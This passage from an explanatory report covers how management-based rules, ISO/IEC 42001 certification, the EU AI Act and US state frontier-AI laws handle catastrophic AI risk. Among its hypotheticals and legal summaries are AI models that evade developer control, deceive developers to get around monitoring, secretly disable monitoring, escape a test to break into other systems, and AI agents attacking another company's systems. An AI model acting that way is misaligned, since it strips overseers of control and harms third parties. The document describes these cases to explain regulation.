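The National Academies committee, whose 14 members included Coglianese, did not try to calculate how much safer management-based rules had made pipelines or oil platforms. It thought the effect on catastrophes was hard to measure because they are so rare. It also found a lack of systematic research on when different kinds of regulation work, and complained that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal.

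A rule's effect is harder to detect when accidents are rare. Suppose a rule prevents 20% of accidents. In a state that normally has 10,000 injuries a year, the total will fall to about 8,000. If the injuries happen independently, chance usually moves the total by only about 100, so the improvement will be obvious. In an industry that expects five disasters in a decade, the same rule reduces the expected number to four, but there is still a 37% chance of five or more. If the rule does nothing, there is a 44% chance of four or fewer, which would make it look as if it had worked.

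One explosion can therefore lead politicians to abandon a rule that was working, and a study that finds no statistically significant fall in disasters is only weak evidence against a planning law.

Studies of frequent harms may not show whether planning laws prevent disasters, because a plan that prevents routine accidents may not prevent disasters. US pipelines had about 280 reportable failures a year from 2006 to 2015, and most were slow leaks rather than sudden ruptures. A company could reduce its leaks by controlling corrosion and still miss a bad weld like the one in San Bruno. Disasters can also happen when several minor failures combine unexpectedly, so a plan that deals with each failure separately may not prevent them.

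The incentives also differ. A factory that uses less solvent sees the savings in its next bill, while a company that spends money to prevent a disaster will probably never know whether the disaster would have happened anyway. Laws on frontier AI are mainly about preventing disasters, so Bennear's results are encouraging about planning in general but are not a good estimate of how well it will work for AI.

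The National Academies suggest that regulators and companies collect data on near misses and other warning signs, which are common enough to count. Pipeline operators have been reluctant to share such data because they fear lawsuits, and Congress created a working group in 2016 to find ways to encourage them. Even good data may not track the risk of a disaster closely enough to serve as a legal standard. The National Academies also warn that regulators may focus on whatever is easiest to measure.

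## What does a certified management system prove?

Many companies write risk plans that no law requires, then pay an outside firm to check that they follow them. They usually work from a management system standard, a voluntary standard for an organisation's procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such standards for the quality of goods and services (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001), and health and safety at work (ISO 45001). In 2023, ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, added one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

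These standards share definitions of terms such as "audit" and "corrective action", so a company with one certificate can reuse some of the work for the next. But they protect different people. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard for AI, quality in ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. Disappointed customers can go elsewhere, so a company has a commercial reason to make its quality system work. If a factory uses ISO 14001 to keep a river clean, many of the people who benefit will never buy anything from the factory. A standard for AI has to protect both customers and outsiders.

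### How a company gets a certificate

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants for employers. It begins by setting the scope of its management system, meaning the products, offices and activities the system will cover. If it also sells a chatbot, it can leave that out and seek a certificate for the ranking software alone.

The company then goes through the plan-do-check-act cycle, as it would under many planning laws. It identifies risks, sets objectives and decides who is responsible for each one. Suppose it decides to test the software every month for bias against older applicants. The team runs the tests and keeps the results. Someone independent of the team does an internal audit, and senior managers review the findings.

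If the audit shows that the team skipped the March test, running it in April would fix that one lapse. A corrective action also requires the company to find out why the team skipped the test and prevent the same lapse from happening again. For example, if the only employee who knew how to run the test was on leave in March, the company could train a second person.

Next, an outside certifier audits the system. The auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and looks at a sample of the records. Suppose the company changed its software 200 times in a year and skipped the required review for 10 of those changes. If the auditor picks 10 changes at random, there is a 59% chance of missing all the lapses. Checking 40 changes would reduce that chance to about 10% but take much longer.

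If the company passes, its certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns every year for a "surveillance audit" and does a renewal audit when the three years are up, according to *ISO 42001:2023*, the software company Salesforce's page about its own certificate.

The auditor mainly compares what the company does with what it planned to do. The shared ISO definitions describe effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". By that measure, a company that meets its target of an error rate below 10% is as effective as one that meets a target of 1%.

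### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies this cycle to organisations that develop or use AI. A company with an ISO 9001 certificate would recognise much of it, including the rules on staff competence, record-keeping and internal audits. The parts specific to AI include a risk assessment and an "impact assessment". *Information technology*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the standard, describes the impact assessment as covering decision-making, safety, fairness and other impacts.

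The two assessments can turn up different problems. In its risk assessment, the recruitment company might note that employers will cancel their contracts if the software often fails. In its impact assessment, it would consider a 58-year-old applicant whom the software ranks low because of the year she graduated. She isn't a customer and will probably never find out why she didn't get an interview, so a company that thought only about its own losses could easily overlook her.

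The company then chooses how to deal with what it has found. An annex to the standard, Annex A, offers 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* gives impact assessment, management of a system over its life cycle, and management of suppliers as examples. Companies don't have to adopt every control, as Mohandas explains in a guide to the annex, but they do have to write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Part of the recruitment company's statement might look like this:

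| Control | Does it apply? | The company's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the software's effects on people | Yes | The rankings influence who gets an interview |
| Manage the software over its life cycle | Yes | Engineers update the model every month |
| Manage suppliers | No | The company built the model and collected the data itself |

An auditor can check some of these reasons for excluding a control against the facts. A company that rents its model from another developer, for example, has no good reason to exclude the control on suppliers. Judging whether an adopted control is strong enough is harder. The controls identify the subjects a company should deal with, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no substantive standard for how accurate, fair or secure a model must be. It has no equivalent of the *Salmonella* limit that US meat plants had to meet alongside their hazard plans.

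The European draft distinguishes "verification" from "validation". Verification means confirming with objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. Validation means confirming this and also that the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. An auditor can verify that the recruitment company ran its bias test every month. To validate the test, someone would have to know whether it can detect the kinds of bias that keep people from getting jobs. That takes expertise in hiring and machine learning as well as auditing.

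### Who checks the certifiers?

A certificate is only useful if customers trust the certifier, so accreditation bodies check the certifiers. According to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States accredits Schellman Compliance, the firm that certified Amazon's cloud business. That board belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, and every country with a member in the forum recognises Schellman's certificates.

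ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Some are meant to prevent conflicts of interest, such as a certifier auditing a system it helped design. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces some of the rules. A certifier may teach a course on AI management systems without a conflict if the course is open to the public and the teacher sticks to generic, publicly available information, but this exemption doesn't cover training for a particular client. A certifier may also visit a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

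These rules keep the certifier from becoming the client's adviser, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

Accreditation also does not fill the gap in ISO/IEC 42001 itself. An accreditation body can check that a certifier has competent auditors and applies the standard properly. But if the standard doesn't limit how often a model may give dangerous answers, even an excellent certifier has no such limit to apply.

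### Reading a certificate

In October 2025, the certifier A-LIGN gave an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is valid until October 2028 and covers the company's AI management system within a defined scope. A-LIGN warns that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. The warning applies to products both inside and outside the scope, and Automation Anywhere may not put the certification mark on any of them.

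The certificate identifies the company's statement of applicability by its version number and date, so a customer who wants to know which controls the company left out, and why, has to read the statement itself.

Developers of frontier models have certificates too. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, again issued by Schellman, in January 2025. The company described it as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's key elements.

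Suppose a developer's procedures require staff to test whether each new model can break into computer networks. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the test and the right manager signed off on the result. But the developer could keep its certificate whether the model succeeded in 5% of its attempts or 95%, as long as staff followed the procedure for handling the result. A customer would have to see the test results and the developer's thresholds to learn how dangerous the model is.

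The scope of the certificate also matters. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and has a separate page for consumer products. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives a date and a general description of the standard, but no scope or model names. A reader would need the scope statement on the certificate to find out whether the audited system covers the training of new models or their use inside the company before release.

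A three-year certificate will also usually outlast the models on sale when the auditor visited, but it covers a process that the company is supposed to apply to each new model. The yearly audits can show whether the company still does so. They can show whether procedures that worked for last year's model are good enough for one with new abilities only if the auditor has the skill to ask and the standard gives grounds to object.

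A company's certificate also does not carry over to its customers. AWS tells customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", although its certificate may make it easier for them to get their own. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a certified cloud service still has to manage the tool's risks.

A missing certificate doesn't prove much either. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists three audit programmes for its enterprise products, all concerned with security and privacy, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them. That doesn't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's, because a developer can test its models carefully without paying anyone to certify its procedures.

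### Do certificates make companies safer?

Certified companies could well have fewer accidents than other companies, but that wouldn't show that certification prevents accidents, because companies choose whether to apply. This is called the selection problem.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies. Half are careful and have two incidents a year each, while the other half are careless and have six. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, partly because they already do most of what the standard requires. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones get certificates, and this changes nothing about how any of them behave, the figures are:

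| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Total incidents | Average per company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | 40 | 10 | 140 | 2.8 |
| Not certified | 10 | 40 | 260 | 5.2 |

Certified companies have 46% fewer incidents, although certification hasn't prevented any. The certificate is useful to a customer choosing a supplier, because a certified supplier is more likely to be careful, but it would mislead a legislature. If a law required all 100 companies to get certified, there would still be 400 incidents, and customers could no longer use the certificate to judge which suppliers are likely to be careful, because the careless companies would have one too.

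Selection can also hide a real benefit of certification. A company that has just had a serious accident may seek a certificate to win back its customers. If many certified companies started with bad records, they could look no safer than uncertified ones even if certification had made them safer.

Researchers can compare each company with its own earlier record, which removes the effect of differences between companies that stay the same over time. But companies often apply for a certificate when something else is changing, such as when a new head of safety is also replacing old equipment. It would be better to study companies that had little choice about getting certified. If a large car maker suddenly demanded certificates from all its suppliers, careful and careless alike, researchers could compare those suppliers with similar companies that supply someone else.

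Certified companies also differ in how they use their procedures between audits. Some follow them every day, while others update the records shortly before each visit, a form of paper compliance. In the voluntary workplace safety programme described earlier, completing an action plan was more closely linked to fewer injuries than enrolling was. If half of the certified companies cut their incidents by 20% and the other half change nothing, a study will find an average fall of about 10%, which describes neither group.

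The effects of certification are harder to study in frontier AI, because there are few developers and disasters are rare. Counting smaller incidents instead could make certification look harmful, because a developer with a good management system may find and record more of them.

### Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate satisfy EU law?

The recruitment company can't use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prove that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act treats AI used in hiring as "high-risk", and Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't align with the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

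ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company a lot of freedom to decide what its management system should achieve. The 2025 draft of the new standard instead defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A company still sets its own quality objectives, but their purpose is to ensure that its AI systems consistently meet those requirements. Each system must also comply when the company puts it on the market, and a certificate for the company's procedures can't establish that.

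A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, wrote the new standard, EN 18286:2026, which was called prEN 18286 in draft. According to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation, the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act.

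The citation creates a "presumption of conformity". If the recruitment company follows EN 18286, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a certificate is only evidence that the company has done so. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, which iTeh Standards lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. But that alone doesn't create the presumption. The Commission must also decide that the standard reflects the Act and cite it in the Official Journal.

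A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be able to reuse some of its procedures to meet EN 18286. The draft of EN 18286 included an annex that matched its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which would help the company identify them. The company would then have to add whatever is missing, and the draft had sections on identifying legal requirements, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

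Even EN 18286 covers only part of the Act. Quality management is one of ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards; others include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The recruitment company could have an exemplary quality management system and still break the law if its software is too inaccurate. The standard is also mainly for providers of high-risk systems, as StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* notes, while developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.

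The presumption gives the people who write these standards considerable influence over how the law works in practice. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but don't take part in the drafting. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

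## What must AI developers write under US state law?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, so most of what is true of California's law applies to all three.

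### Who has to comply in California?

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Operations used in later training count toward this total. For example, a company that uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it has used 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the law applies.

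Only a large frontier developer has to write a framework, which is a plan for preventing disasters. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A research lab with no revenue therefore counts as large if a big technology company owns it. An independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would have to publish a basic report on each model, but not a framework.

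The legislature acknowledged this gap, writing that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### Which dangers count?

The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The model must also do one of the following:

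- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Some hypothetical disasters show where the limits are:

| Event | Is it covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
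| A model gives a terrorist expert help in making a virus that kills 200 people | Yes | Help with a biological weapon |
| A model acting on its own shuts down a power grid and causes $3 billion in damage | Yes | A cyberattack without human oversight |
| Criminals direct the model through each step of the same attack | Probably not | Humans were in charge |
| A model helps 100,000 swindlers steal $20,000 each | No | The losses total $2 billion, but not in one incident |
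| The developer's shares lose $50 billion in value | No | Loss of equity doesn't count as property damage |

SB 53 also excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, and harm from lawful activities of the federal government.

The third row matters because helping human hackers is one of the more familiar dangers of AI. A developer can cover this danger in its framework anyway, but it's less clear that the state could enforce that part. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a company could argue that its promises about other risks are voluntary.

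### What goes into the framework?

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The law sets the topics but leaves the important decisions about each one to the developer.

| Topic the framework must cover | What the developer decides |
| --- | --- |
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Capability thresholds for catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds are and how to test for them |
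| Safeguards based on the test results | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
| Review of the results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | What result, if any, would stop a release |
| Use of outside assessors | Whom to hire and what they can examine |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
| Security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | How much protection they need, and against whom |
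| Critical safety incidents | How to detect and respond to them |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible for carrying out the framework |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | How to assess and limit those risks |

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have made developers describe their testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final wording makes it harder to prove that a vague framework breaks the law. A company that writes "we test our models for dangerous cyber abilities and apply appropriate safeguards" has arguably described its approach, though a court might disagree.

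SB 53 is much more specific about timing and publication. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The "system cards" that many developers already publish with new models can serve as the report.

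Developers can remove information from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the type of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. The transparency report doesn't cover that period. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

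### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out some events that most people would consider serious. The theft of a model's weights, even by spies, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. So if a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, the law doesn't necessarily require the developer to report it.

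Two other kinds of incident don't require an injury. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which could be $1 billion in property damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges whether the risk is materially higher, so it has some room to decide that a worrying event was not reportable.

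### Misleading statements and whistleblowers

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements are exempt only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly makes a false claim such as "we ran every test in our framework" could still put the company in breach.

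Outsiders will rarely know that such a statement is false, but employees might. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger.

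These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who hears that the company skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees have fairly strong protection. If a safety researcher shows that speaking up contributed to being fired, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the researcher anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and share the concerns with directors and officers every quarter.

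### What does a violation cost?

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026 can't. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

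SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents. But its penalty clause doesn't mention them, so they face no penalty under SB 53 if they fail to do so.

SB 53 also doesn't limit what the state can do under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general asked for court orders as well as money. SB 53 doesn't provide for a court order to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

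### A binding plan without a minimum level of safety

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. This makes the company's own promises enforceable, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics the framework must cover. A developer can set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, or promise only weak safeguards for a model that does. No state official has to approve the framework, and SB 53 gives no one the power to reject it for being too weak. A developer can therefore leave out any safety measure that would cost it more than it gains, as in the earlier model of a firm's incentives.

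The attorney general might find ways to challenge a very weak framework. If a company publicly described its safeguards as strong without good reason to think so, that could be a misleading statement. A framework that skipped one of the ten topics would not be a "compliant document". The attorney general might also argue that the topic on standards sets a minimum, though a company only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them. These arguments would be weak against a company that was honest about promising very little.

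Legislators had considered going further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have restricted the use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar rule, which Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes as a ban on releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Under such a rule, a court could have found a release unlawful even if the developer had followed its plan.

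New York repealed the ban before it took effect. When Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The term "unreasonable risk" does give a developer little idea of which models it can release. Britain's standard for offshore platforms is also very general, but companies there find out whether they have met it when the regulator reviews their safety cases. New York could have tried a similar review instead of dropping the ban.

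### How New York and Illinois differ

Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

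| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must write a framework | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
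| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
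| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's maximum penalties are much lower than in the original act, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

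The ten framework topics are the same in all three states, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This wording could help New York challenge a vague framework that California would have to accept, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the New York and California frameworks identical.

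New York's new office can also write rules, including ones that make developers disclose more, for example by sending their frameworks to the office or providing more information after an incident. This would help officials compare frameworks and notice weak ones. The office probably could not use this power to set a maximum level of risk, because it can only write rules to implement the act, and the act has no such limit.

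From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the programme's running costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a company can't lose its right to operate because its safety plan is poor. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

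CalMatters reports that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's duties on frameworks and transparency reports.

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duty to publish transparency reports begins. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028, but the bill delays only the framework and the audit, so a cautious developer would publish the reports from January 2027.

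### What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

The developer in the earlier example promised to offer a model only to vetted security companies if the model could break into a practice network in more than half of its attempts. The developer also promised in its framework to move the weights of such a model to more secure computers before staff use the model extensively. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and sells its models in all three states. On 1 March 2028, a new model succeeds in 60% of its attempts.

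The company doesn't have to tell anyone that day, because crossing a threshold isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states. But it must follow its own framework, so it has to secure the weights before its staff use the model extensively. It can continue training only because it didn't commit in the framework to stopping.

Suppose the company then changes its mind about the threshold, releases the model, and has an incident two months later. If the laws stay as they are, its deadlines would be:

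| Date in 2028 | Event | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The model crosses the threshold | Apply the safeguards promised in the framework, in all three states |
| 1 April | Three months have passed since the last summary of risks from internal use | Send a new summary of any such assessment to the responsible body in each state |
| 14 May | The company raises the threshold from 50% to 80% | Publish the new framework and the reasons by 13 June, in all three states |
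| 15 May | It releases the model to everyone | Publish the transparency report by the time of release; Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format |
| 8 July | Staff find records suggesting that the model secretly disabled the company's monitoring | Report to New York and Illinois by 11 July, if the records give good reason to believe this was a critical safety incident |
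| 10 July | An investigation confirms it | Report to California by 25 July |

California could also argue that the company discovered the incident on 8 July, which would move the company's deadline to 23 July. If the model's behaviour put lives in imminent danger, the company would have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority.

The officials would probably first hear about the model's abilities in the April summary, a month after the test. They might not learn much from it, because it has to cover only risks from internal use. The public might not hear about the abilities until the release in May. Illinois's auditor would examine the company's conduct at some point in the year, and the company would have 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy.

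The change on 14 May is the most troubling part of the example because it lets the company release the model to everyone without breaking its new framework. The model's score of 60% is now below the threshold. The company must give a reason for the change, but no official has to accept that reason, and the public may not see it until four weeks after the release.

A state could argue that the old framework still bound the company on 15 May, because the company hadn't published the new one yet. The laws don't settle this, but the company could avoid the problem by publishing the new framework a day before the release.

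If the company had instead kept the 50% threshold and still released the model to everyone, it would have broken its framework in all three states. The maximum fines for one violation in each state would total $3 million, which the company earns in about 13 hours, so it might reasonably decide that an early release was worth the risk of a fine. But a court could count several violations, and the company might lose customers or face a lawsuit under another law. Those possibilities would probably deter a company of this size more than the $3 million would.

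### Has the federal government displaced these laws?

Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws by early December 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a year earlier. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP explains. It doesn't itself override any state law, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so an agency or a court would have to take further action to stop a state from enforcing one.

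Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Until something like this passes, developers will have to plan for all three states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that these laws together have created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. If so, a developer would probably write one framework detailed enough for New York and use the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents everywhere.

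The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's rule. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

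## What does the European Union require?

Like the US state laws, the EU's AI Act leaves developers to write their own plans, but it separately requires them to reduce the risks of their models. A developer that makes weak promises and keeps them can therefore comply with the state laws but break EU law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

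### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could cause widespread damage, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* adds that the Commission can designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

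The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, and the EU has no revenue test. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have to comply in the EU but wouldn't count as a frontier developer in California.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
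- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks, whereas California requires them to describe their approach to mitigation and then follow it. Article 55 is therefore a substantive standard, though a very general one, because it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. British offshore law is also general, but its "reasonably practicable" test sets a point at which a company can stop.

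### What a plan must contain under the Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Together, they effectively require any developer that signs to write a risk plan.

The developer first writes a safety framework. It has to cover the developer's thresholds, the safeguards for each one, and who is responsible for managing the risks. It also has to include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest threshold its models have reached so far. This forecast could give officials time to prepare, and the US state laws don't require one.

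Next, the developer identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also consider other possible risks, such as major accidents, discrimination and damage to public mental health. This range of risks is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. For example, the Code covers a model that makes hacking much easier for criminals even if they direct every step of the attack themselves, while California's definition probably doesn't.

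The developer then analyses each risk. It runs evaluations, including open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and works out how the model could lead to harm. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate".

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code calls capability thresholds "systemic risk tiers". They must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and must leave a safety margin.

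Suppose a developer decides that it can safely release a model that breaks into a practice network in fewer than 50% of attempts. The model succeeds in 45%, but the developer's past tests have underestimated its models by up to 10 percentage points because customers later found better ways to use them. A margin of 10 points lowers the limit to 40%, which the model exceeds.

The developer may then continue to develop or use the model, or release it, only after making the risk acceptable, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model, and repeating the assessment.

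The developer still decides what "acceptable" means. The Code limits this freedom mainly by requiring much of the work to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The minimum standard should therefore rise as methods improve, but the companies strongly influence it. OSHA's reliance on "good engineering practices" has a similar weakness.

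The requirements for protecting a model from theft are more specific. A developer must defend against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code lists security measures, and a developer can replace one only with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from these requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one.

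### Reports, outside evaluators and updates

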